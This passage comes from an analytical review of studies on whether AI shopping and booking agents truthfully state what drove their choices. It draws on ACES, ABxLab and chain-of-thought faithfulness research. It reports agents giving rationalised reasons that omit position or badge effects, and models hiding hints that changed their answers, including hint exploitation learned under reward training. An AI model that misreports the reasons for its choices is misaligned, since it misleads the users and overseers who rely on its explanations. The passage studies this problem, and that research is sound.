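We can apply these weights to the headphones from the opening example. Suppose the $79 pair sits directly above the $72 pair, its badge is an "Overall Pick" tag, and the pairs otherwise differ only in price and rating (4.6 and 4.4). The table shows how often each model would buy the $79 pair, first on the original page and then after a single swap.

| Page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
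|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Ratings swapped | 76% | 51% | 72% |
| Positions swapped | 66% | 78% | 92% |
| Tag moved to the $72 pair | 73% | 85% | 34% |

On the original page, all three agents nearly always buy the $79 pair, and each might explain that it chose the pair with the higher rating. The rating does influence GPT-4.1's choice most, and swapping the ratings makes it choose each pair about half the time. Gemini's choice depends much more on the tag than on the rating, and only moving the tag makes it prefer the other pair. Claude Sonnet 4's choice depends most on position. The same explanation would therefore be fairly good from one model and poor from another, and the user would have no way to know which they had received.

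The calculation assumes that the weights carry over to headphones and to a page with only two listings. It also uses a logit formula, in which each attribute adds to the score separately, so it can't represent an agent that looks at badges only when the ratings are close. The formula also implies that the ratio between two listings' shares stays the same whatever else is on the page. People's choices often violate this, for example when they switch to a mid-priced product once a more expensive one appears beside it, and agents may do the same.

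### Drivers that nobody edited

The product term in the formula stands for everything about a product that the experimenters did not vary, and it matters a good deal. When Allouah and colleagues changed only the order of the listings and repeated the shopping task 1,000 times for each kind of product, agents often concentrated their purchases on a few favourites and never bought some of the others. The favourites differed between models, and updating a model could change them even when the catalogue stayed the same.

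The wording of a listing is part of the reason. In another experiment, the researchers had a second language model rewrite the description of one product in each category. They showed it the page and every product's share of purchases, and told it to make the description more appealing to the buying agent without inventing features. They then compared 200 runs before the rewrite with 200 after, using the same sequence of page orders.

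On average, the rewritten product gained 2.7 points of choice share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but some of the others made a very large one. A mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

This complicates any test of stated reasons. Suppose an agent says it chose a mousepad for its non-slip base, a feature that came last in the old description and comes first in the new one. An experimenter who had edited only ratings, prices and positions would find no support for that reason and might count it as false, even though it could well be true.

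The position effects persist without screenshots. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list, like a feed that a shop might provide for agents. Each entry had a number, a title, a price and fields such as "overall_pick: true". Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, and the "Overall Pick" tag kept its large effect. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its influence in either format.

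### ABxLab: two products and a human comparison

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials, each of them a choice between two products.

The researchers paired products that a shopper might hesitate between. Both products came from the same category, their ratings were at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale (half a star out of five), and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. A language model removed products whose titles already contained praise such as "top-rated", because it would have acted as a badge that the researchers did not control. The agents read the pages as HTML text, without images, and could scroll. A trial ended when the agent put something in the cart or had taken ten actions.

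The researchers also recruited 30 people online. Each person made 50 choices from the same pairs, so together they covered all 1,500 versions of the task.

People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose an option if they saw it first, 5 points if it had a higher rating, 9.4 points if it had a lower price and 9.9 points if it had a badge. Each of these attributes affected agents more, often three to ten times as much. The largest effect exceeded 90 points, which means the attribute almost determined the choice. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers".

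"Biased" seems the right word for an agent swayed by the order of the products, but not for one swayed by ratings. A user who asks for the better product probably wants the one with the higher rating, other things being equal, and an agent that always picks it isn't making a mistake. Some of the ten badges also carry useful information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each item, and "cannot be returned" is a good reason to hesitate. An average over all ten badges mixes these with purely decorative ones such as "This product is a best seller!"

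The human figures are also surprisingly low. A half-star difference should sway people who care about quality by more than 5 points, and it would be odd if a line of promotional text really mattered more to them than the rating. Some participants may have clicked through quickly, since they were paid to make 50 choices between products they would never receive. Random clicking pulls every effect towards zero, which would make agents look more extreme by comparison.

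ACES provides a check on this for prices. When a product has a small market share, its price coefficient in the logit is roughly an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in price. The three ACES models had elasticities between −1.6 and −2.2, which Allouah and colleagues note are broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers buying particular brands. So the agents in ACES respond to prices about as strongly as people spending their own money, while the agents in ABxLab respond far more strongly than people in a survey. The two studies used different pages and mostly different models, but part of the gap may well come from the survey.

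### Weights or a rule?

An agent might follow a rule such as "buy the one with the higher rating, and if the ratings are equal, buy the cheaper one" instead of weighing attributes against each other. Economists call this a lexicographic rule because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

When the ratings differ, an agent that follows the rule can say "I chose it for its higher rating" and be completely right, because price played no part in the choice. The same explanation from an agent that weighs rating against price would leave out the role of price.

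Matching the attributes one at a time, as ABxLab does, is a good way to look for such a rule. Suppose an agent follows the rule strictly. If two products had different ratings, changing a price would never change its pick. If the ratings were equal, it would always pick the cheaper product. If the prices were equal too, the choice would have to depend on something outside the rule, perhaps a badge or the order of the tabs. The same attribute can therefore look irrelevant in one experiment and decisive in another without any change in the agent, and an experimenter who tested only unmatched pairs would report that price is not a driver.

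The ACES results don't fit a strict version of the rule. Under it, the product with the highest rating would win on nearly every page, regardless of price or position. Instead, an extra tenth of a star raises a 10% share to between 15% and 20%, and row, price and tags all have clear effects on pages where the ratings differ. GPT-4.1 comes closest to the strict rule, with a rating coefficient more than 1.5 times those of the other two models. A looser rule remains possible, in which an agent treats ratings within about a tenth of a star as equal and then compares prices. The logit would show such a rule as moderate weights on both rating and price.

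### What a driver is worth in money

Percentage points are also a weak measure of how much an attribute matters because they depend on how consistently the agent chooses. Suppose two agents both regard a badge as worth a 10% higher price. The first chooses rather haphazardly, with a logit price coefficient of −2, and the second very consistently, with a coefficient of −30. If two products differ only in the badge, the first agent picks the one with the badge 55% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The badge therefore raises choice share by 5 points for the first agent and 45 points for the second, even though both would give it up for the same discount.

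More consistent choices could account for some of the difference between agents and people in ABxLab. Cherep and colleagues ran most of their models at a temperature close to zero, which makes choices very consistent. Consistency alone would enlarge every effect, including the effects of good reasons.

Choice shares also stop being informative near 100%. If a badge were worth 20% of the price to the consistent agent, the agent would pick the product with the badge 99.6% of the time, hardly more than the 95% for a badge worth half as much. To tell these badges apart, an experimenter can lower the price of the product without the badge until the agent picks each product equally often. That discount is what the badge is worth to the agent.

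The logit gives a similar figure without any new runs. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient removes the effect of how consistently the agent chooses. For Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio for the top row is 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754. Since the formula uses the logarithm of the price, a listing moved to the top row keeps some advantage until its price rises by a factor of e^0.754, or about 2.1. The next table shows the price rise that would exactly cancel the benefit of other attributes.

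| Benefit | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to buy a $150 pair of headphones in the top row as the same pair for about $70 in the bottom row. The largest figures call for some caution because they assume the formula still holds when a price doubles. Even so, a user who would never knowingly pay twice as much because of where a product appears on the page might well want the agent to mention position before rating.

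Prices also make it easier to say which omissions matter. Few people would care if an agent's explanation left out an attribute worth 1% of the product's price, but leaving out one worth as much as the product itself would be a serious omission.

### What the agent opens, and how long it reasons

In ACES, the agent sees all eight listings in a single screenshot. On a real site, it usually sees a list of results first and has to decide which to open, so position can affect the choice before the agent has compared anything.

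Suppose an agent opens the top result 90% of the time and a lower result 60% of the time (these numbers are invented). It buys 40% of the listings it opens, regardless of their position on the page. It therefore buys the top result 36% of the time and the lower one 24% of the time. Position makes a difference of 12 percentage points, even though the agent ignored it when choosing between the listings it had read. If the agent explained only why it preferred one opened listing to another, its explanation would omit the effect of position.

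Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separated these two stages in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the agents' behavior with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but the drop was smaller. Unlike people, they were also least likely to open listings in the middle of the page. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make poorer use of information from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end.

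The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did before acting, a setting that many recent models offer. Position affected the final choice mainly when this setting was low. In every model with a penalty for middle listings, more reasoning also reduced that penalty. Wadi and Ma suggest that when agents do the searching, the attributes shown in a listing may matter more than its placement, and that a user's exposure to position bias depends on how the agent is configured.

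Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of ACES because they considered them too slow for shopping, and they turned off optional reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If position effects are strongest in models that reason least, the ACES estimates are probably on the high side. They may still describe many real purchases, since reasoning takes time and money and a company that runs a shopping agent for millions of people has a strong incentive to limit it.

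ABxLab tested a wider range of models. Its 17 models included several that reason before answering, such as GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as well as small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano. Treating "agents" as one group in its results is therefore risky, because one model could show a 90-point effect while another shows a much smaller one.

### How well the results carry over to newer models

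Nearly all the models in ACES and ABxLab date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports the same general findings: position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored listings, a large benefit from the shop's endorsement, and a preference for products that are cheaper, better rated and more reviewed. It gives no coefficients, so it can't show whether position has become less important.

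Other researchers have begun to apply the same method to other purchases. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* fits a conditional logit to models' choices between two or three hotels that differ in price, stars and review scores. It tests models including Claude Haiku 4.5 on each set of hotels twice, once in the original order and once in a swapped order.

To estimate how much each attribute counts, a study has to include position in its formula. The project's documentation treats an agent's preference for the first option as something that cancels out of the estimates, but only what all the options share cancels out, and only one option comes first. Leaving position out makes the other weights look too small. With the Claude Sonnet 4 figures from ACES, for instance, a rating advantage of 0.2 stars should add 0.98 to the score, but an experimenter who averaged over both orders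 and ignored position would estimate 0.71. Swapping the order keeps a study from confusing position with the other attributes, but it doesn't correct this underestimate.

The direction of most effects seems fairly stable across these studies, but their size and the favoured position on the page vary. To test whether GPT-5.1 explains its purchases truthfully, an experimenter will have to measure what drives that model's choices under the reasoning setting its users have. An experimenter who relied on results from GPT-4.1 instead could mark true explanations as false.

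## Do shopping and booking agents name what moved them?

Very few studies compare agents' stated reasons with their choices. Cherep and colleagues did so in an appendix to ABxLab, using a language model to label what the agents had written. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used copies of real shopping and booking sites to compare what agents wrote with what they clicked. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues asked agents for a reason before every purchase but made little use of the answers.

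More often, researchers collect no reasons. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, report 113,472 trials in which language models chose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines. One product's description included an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of sentence, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset the sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Because the models could answer only "Left" or "Right", the study measures how strongly the sentence affected their choices but can't show whether they would give it as a reason.

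### What agents wrote in ABxLab

The agents in ABxLab had to "add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart." Their instructions also told them to visit every tab and write down everything they would need if they never saw the page again. In an example from the paper, an agent opens the page for a $38.99 headset with a rating of 70% from two reviews. It notes the price, the rating, the number of reviews, the product code, the features, and the badge used in this trial, a warning that the headset cannot be returned.

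Cherep and colleagues gave GPT-4o the agents' thoughts and notes, along with the text of the badge (which the researchers call a nudge). They asked it to say whether the agent had explicitly mentioned the price, the rating, the badge or anything else, and then to list which of these had decided the choice, with a quotation as support. The distinction between what an agent mentioned and what decided its choice matters because the instructions made the agents write down nearly everything.

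The researchers found that the attributes agents mentioned "align well" with the effects measured by editing the pages. They chart the coding results but give no correlation or other measure of how close the match is. This is still some evidence that agents' reasons aren't arbitrary, since the agents could have mentioned attributes that had no effect on their choices.

Cherep and colleagues also hoped to find a lexicographic rule in the agents' thoughts and notes, in which agents compare ratings first, then prices if ratings tie, then badges if prices tie too. The agents' choices fit this rule fairly well. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the cheaper product had an advantage of 15 percentage points in ordinary pairs and 83 points in pairs with equal ratings. A badge gave a product an advantage of 8 points in ordinary pairs and 48 points when both ratings and prices were equal. But the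 researchers found little sign of the full rule in what the agents wrote.

That is a smaller problem than it sounds, because an agent that follows the rule needs to cite only the attribute that settled the choice. Its stated reason should change between sets of trials, from the rating in ordinary pairs to the price when ratings are equal, and to the badge when ratings and prices are both equal.

The researchers trust the experiments more than the coding because the agents' text may not reflect how they decided. They also suspect that GPT-4o may have misread the text, because it so often answered "other". But "other" may often have been the right answer. Each pair contained two different products, such as noise-cancelling headphones and an office headset, so an agent could sensibly cite the noise cancelling.

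### The missing category

GPT-4o could choose from the categories price, rating, badge and "other". There was no separate category for the order in which the agent saw the products, although order had a significant effect on 13 of the 17 models when the ratings were equal, usually in favour of the product they saw second.

Showing a product first raised the chance that GPT-4.1 Nano would pick it by 89 to 93 percentage points, depending on the set of trials. Rating, price and badge made no significant difference to its choices in any set. If the model wrote that it had chosen the product with the higher rating, the judge would record "rating". If it wrote that it had bought the first product it saw, the judge would record "other", the same category used for remarks about brands and battery life. The three named categories therefore cover attributes that hardly affected this model, and position,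 the true explanation for its choices, has no category of its own. As a result, the analysis can't show whether any agent ever reports a position effect.

The judge's instructions also hide a second kind of mistake. They exclude any attribute with the same value for both products from the deciding factors. Such an attribute can't have decided the choice, but an agent may still cite it as a reason. If an agent falsely claimed to have picked the higher rating when the ratings were equal, a judge that followed its instructions would leave the claim out.

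GPT-4o also had to count a mention of the number of reviews as a mention of the rating, even though the experiments estimated only the effect of the rating. An agent that preferred an option with 2,000 reviews to one with two, and gave that as its reason, would therefore count as having mentioned the rating.

### Agreement on average

Even with better categories, a match between average mentions and average effects wouldn't show that individual reasons are right. Suppose the rating decides 60 of an agent's 100 purchases and the price decides 40, and the agent cites the rating 60 times and the price 40 times. The totals match, but the agent might have cited the price for 40 of the purchases that the rating decided, and the rating for all 40 that the price decided. Only 20 of its 100 reasons would then be correct. If it had cited the two attributes at random in the same proportions, about 52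 would be correct.

The totals are little help to a user, who reads one reason for one purchase, but they could help a company that wants to know roughly what influences its agent's choices.

The ABxLab trials would allow a closer check, because the badge appeared on one product of each pair in some trials and on the other product in the rest. If an agent's pick follows the badge from one product to the other, the badge very probably decided it, especially at the low temperature most of the models used. A researcher could measure how often the stated reasons in these cases omit the badge, though some of the switches would still be due to chance.

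The human volunteers in ABxLab also briefly explained every choice, but Cherep and colleagues report no analysis of these 1,500 explanations. The badge was the only attribute with a statistically significant effect on people's choices. Counting how many explanations mention it would show whether agents are any worse than people at explaining choices between the same products.

### Shopping and booking for Sarah

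Gebreegziabher and colleagues had people read the agents' text. They copied six well-known sites, including Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp and Airbnb, and created 14 tasks for agents to do on the copies, such as buying headphones, booking a flight from Chicago to Singapore, and renting a car for a family vacation. They tested four agents. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 operated a browser through the same software, and the fourth was Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent.

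In most runs, the agents worked for "Sarah", a 30-year-old with one stated value or preference. The six values included frugality, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and the six preferences included luxury and vegan food. In the baseline runs, the agents received only the task. The researchers discarded runs that never reached the final page, which left 427. Of these, 55 were baseline runs, or about four per task (one from each agent).

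In the baseline runs, which are closest to the errand with the good pair of headphones, the agents leaned towards what the researchers call frugality and conformity. All the milk and headphones they bought came from the cheapest 40% of the options. The shoes they bought cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all the shoes on offer. The agents often justified these purchases with phrases such as "this seems affordable" or "discount available". When prices did little to help them choose, they tended to cite ratings instead, and they treated best-seller badges as reasons to buy.

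The agents' stated reasons match their choices on frugality. For conformity, the evidence is mainly the stated reasons themselves, because the researchers don't report how much ratings or badges affected baseline choices. Concluding that the agents' behavior was conformist therefore requires trusting their explanations.

The price figures also come from very few purchases, roughly a dozen if the three shopping tasks had about four baseline runs each. The mean price rank equals the median for both shoes and headphones, as we would expect if the agents had bought only one or two different products in each case.

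The agents may also have bought cheap products without comparing prices. On each copied site, a small language model ranked the search results, with instructions to consider price and value as well as relevance. The site then reused that order whenever an agent entered the same query. The researchers mention that the default choice in many tasks was usually the first option on the screen. If cheaper products tended to appear near the top, an agent could take the first acceptable result, pay a low price, and truthfully write that it seemed affordable. Position would then have influenced the choice without the agent naming it, as may have happened with the stockings. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't shuffle the results.

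### How the researchers identified rationalisation

Gebreegziabher and colleagues' strongest claim about stated reasons is that discounts and advertisements often overrode Sarah's values and produced "rationalizations that masked rather than reflected value-consistent reasoning".

Three researchers read different parts of the logs and sorted the agents' reasoning into three themes. In interpretive reasoning, the agent works out what a value means on a particular page. In procedural reasoning, it lists the steps or filters that will satisfy the user. In rationalisation, it talks about the value but then follows a generic cue, for example by clicking on a discount after discussing universalism.

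The researchers don't report how often two of them would have assigned the same passage to the same theme. They show the frequency of each theme in a diagram but give no counts in the text. The remaining evidence is the examples, which differ a good deal.

When agents bought headphones for a frugal Sarah, they consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less. One agent wrote that its headphones were "originally priced at $107.99, now $89.99" and seemed a good option considering the discount. If a cheaper pair was available, the discount was a weak reason for a frugal buyer to choose these headphones. But it may well have driven the agent's choice, so the stated reason could still be faithful.

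In other examples, the agents seem more likely to have left out what drove their choices. Some wrote about the environment and then bought the item with the larger discount. Others said they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés for a Sarah who valued tradition, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. One of them explained that higher ratings or certain prices might "suggest a traditional setting". When no suitable product was in view, an agent might reason that organic milk was innovative.

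The agents' words and actions did sometimes match. A DeepSeek agent with the same tradition persona said it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, then read the descriptions for signs of who owned them. In a flight task, GPT-4o filtered for shorter flights, checked the connections and compared the alternatives before choosing. These runs suggest that agents can act on the reasons they give, but nobody edited the pages to test whether ownership or flight time decided the final choice. The paper doesn't report separately how often reasons matched for flights, hotels or cars, so we know even less about booking agents than about shopping agents.

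### What the instructions and badges can explain

The instructions probably produced some of the rationalisations. They told agents to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value, and added: "Only refer to the mentioned value and do not make up new values." An agent working for a Sarah who cares about nature, for example, can't easily say it favoured the discounted milk to save her money, because frugality is not her stated value. It can talk about nature or leave the value out. The runs with personas therefore show that agents will justify a choice in terms they were given, but are weak evidence of how often agents would give a false reason if they were free to give any reason.

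It is also unclear whether the badges drove the choices. Gebreegziabher and colleagues put badges in six of the 14 tasks and kept them on the same listings in every run. They never showed an agent the same page without the badges, or with the discount badge on a different pair of headphones. A discounted pair might also have come from a popular brand or appeared near the top of the page. The agents may have followed the badge, as the researchers believe, but the design can't separate the badge's effect from that of everything else about the listing.

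Their statistical evidence is about how many steps the agents took. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it averaged 2.6 steps in tasks with badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. DeepSeek and Claude also took significantly fewer steps with badges, while the difference for Operator was smaller and not statistically significant. But the tasks with badges were different from those without, and buying something usually took fewer steps than renting a car anyway. The researchers adjusted for the type of task, which helps, but they couldn't compare the same task with and without badges.

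They also coded whether each action carried out the value that the agent had discussed, which is the study's closest measure of whether reasons matched behavior. Runs in which the two matched were about 1.8 steps longer on average than runs in which the action contradicted or ignored the value. Agents may act on their reasons more often when they look around for longer. But the link is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an effect size of 0.13, which would mean that the match accounted for 13% of the variation in the number of steps, but the F statistic in the same sentence (6.53, with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom) implies about 3%.

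### The reasons that ACES collected

ACES comes closest to having everything a direct test needs, because Allouah and colleagues randomised the listings and asked the agent to explain each purchase before making it. The agent also had to state its assumptions about the user and any missing information that affected its decision. The main experiment includes 11,640 choices by three models, so there should be about as many explanations to compare with the estimated drivers.

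The researchers report only the agents' choices from that experiment. The explanations they discuss come from simpler tests, in which the eight products were identical except for a price or a rating, and only from runs in which the agent chose wrongly. Such runs were common for some models. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

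Allouah and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation for these failures but don't say how common each was. Some agents treated all the products as identical. Some noticed the best copy but bought another one without justifying it. Others gave a reason for rejecting the best copy, such as preferring the "standard" price, thinking the lower price might be a display error, or seeing no significant advantage in the difference.

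The failure rates offer a rough check on these explanations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed about half as often when the discount was 10% as when it was 1%. If it had been rejecting discounted copies because their prices looked like errors, it should have failed more often with the larger discount, which should look more suspicious. The pattern fits much better with an agent that overlooked the price difference or didn't care about it.

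The explanation that agents prefer the standard value passes a similar check. If all eight copies have different ratings, there is no standard to prefer, so failures should become rarer. GPT-4o's failure rate fell from 71.7% to 16.0% when the ratings varied at random between 4.4 and 4.7. But an agent that had overlooked one unusual rating among seven identical ones could show the same drop, because varied ratings are harder to miss. Counts of what each model said in each test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

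None of these reasons explains why the agent bought the particular copy it did. Preferring the standard price rules out one listing and leaves seven that are identical except for their place on the page. The choice among those seven can only depend on position or chance, and the researchers list neither as an explanation. An agent that described its purchase as the best product would therefore be wrong.

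The researchers have released the pages from the main experiment as a data set, *ACE-BB* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). It contains each listing's title, price, rating, badges and position, with a screenshot of each page, but has no field for the agent's explanation. Someone could collect explanations by running the pages again with the ACES software, which saves a record of each agent's whole session. They could then compare how often each model mentions an attribute with that attribute's weight in its choices.

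In some runs, Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, but this made no significant difference to the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The explanations from these runs would be especially useful to read. Agents still had to give the factors behind each choice, so many may have said that position played no part. For these two models, the choices show that this would often have been false.

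## Can language models report what drives their choices in other tests?

Researchers have compared models' explanations with what drove their answers far more often in other tasks than in shopping. In the experiment most similar to choosing between listings, researchers gave models a set of preferences, let them choose, and then asked them what those preferences were.

### Reporting hidden weights

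*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. He always chose the condo with the higher weighted total.

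The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. These 5,000 examples showed which option the character picked but not the character's weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those choices, much as Allouah and colleagues did for listings. The estimates correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences well.

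Finally, the researchers gave the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. Each question came in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't infer their preferences from earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The hidden weights were random, so common sense was little help in guessing them. The original models, which hadn't seen the characters' choices, gave reports that correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

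If the real and reported weights followed a joint bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reports put two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shopping agent's reports would then roughly reflect its priorities, but they would often rank price above the rating when the rating had mattered more.

After the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose considerably, to 0.74 and 0.75. By the same calculation, the reports would now order two attributes correctly about 77% of the time. That is within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes and films.

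The improvement also carried over to preferences the models hadn't been trained to have. Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This is closer to a vague errand, where the agent also has to supply its own criteria. Training on the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

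However, common sense could explain part of this last result. A general assumption that most people like low prices could lead a model to choose cheap cereal and report that price matters, even if it has no access to how it chose. The random weights made this unlikely in the first experiment, but the new characters had no random weights.

As in Morris and colleagues' study of people, nobody would mind citing any of the attributes. The models reported general weights instead of explaining one purchase, and they didn't have to notice a badge or admit that the first option had an advantage. An agent could do very well on this test and still never mention that a listing was in the top row.

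### Stored facts and particular decisions

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result on models' self-reports. But it repeats a caution from Plunkett and colleagues that fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model could then report that fact without access to the process behind its choice.

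Other evidence on this question is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a more favorable result, in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding a fixed signal to its internal activity, and the model's descriptions of itself still reflected the change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. It also covers a study in which models' stated judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

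A stored fact about how an agent usually chooses is good enough for a shopper as long as it fits the purchase. An agent that has learned it usually goes by ratings, and says so every time, will be right about most purchases but wrong about one it chose because of a badge. To explain that purchase correctly, it needs information about that particular decision.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals researchers can inspect. They found that a model can learn to choose well long before it can say how it chooses. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers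 never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate in this way, and those of two mid-sized models tended to be the opposite of the truth.

The researchers looked for the difference by removing the newly trained parts of the 32-billion-parameter model layer by layer. The later version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that a preference stored too late in the network can still guide a choice but can't reach the layers that put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did much better at reporting them when only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers were trained.

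The researchers also measured whether models used the same internal components for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Such a measure could eventually help check explanations without editing web pages. But they built all the accurate reporters on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the model version. Outsiders also can't use the measure on a commercial agent without access to the model's internals.

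### Hints that changed the answer

The contrary evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, they put solved examples before a question, each with the correct answer listed first. Models followed the pattern and favoured the first option in the new question. Their explanations generally justified that answer on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern.

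Turpin and colleagues' models behaved like a shopping agent that buys the top listing and says it chose the product for its rating. But the models had just seen a run of examples in which the first answer was correct, whereas a shopping agent usually favours a position without having seen such examples.

Later researchers applied the method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue had affected its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

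Chen, Benton and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), finding that models usually didn't acknowledge hints that had changed their answers. They asked exam questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time in this study and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

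Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. With the five kinds that added text, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and compared its verdicts with those of a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other models.

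| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's count | Acknowledged, by keyword search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
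| Someone got this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. The keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. So the difference between mentioning an attribute and giving it as the reason matters as much here as it does for ratings and badges.

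Models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall by Claude's count, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more generous judge. Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for the same model. Since similar tests gave DeepSeek-R1 three quite different scores, a single disclosure rate is weak evidence of how a model would explain its purchases.

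Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that gave an expert's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same holds in online shopping, an agent might mention a suspicious message on a page but not an ordinary best-seller badge.

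For the sixth hint, which would have been the most informative about position, Young rearranged the options so that the suggested wrong answer always came first. Only 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3%) switched to it, and Young left these out of the comparison of hints. Position mattered much more in ACES, perhaps because an exam question has a right answer that a model can work out, unlike a request for good headphones.

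Models also mentioned the hint far more often in their chains of thought, which users may not see, than in their final answers. A simple keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress mentions of the hint, though a short answer to an exam question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a shopper who sees only the agent's final message would miss the information.

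All these hints reveal or suggest an answer, and few product pages do that so bluntly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test closer to an edited listing. It looks for details in job, loan and university applications that change a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. However, the model sees one application at a time, so it doesn't choose between candidates.

### Cues that the agent finds for itself

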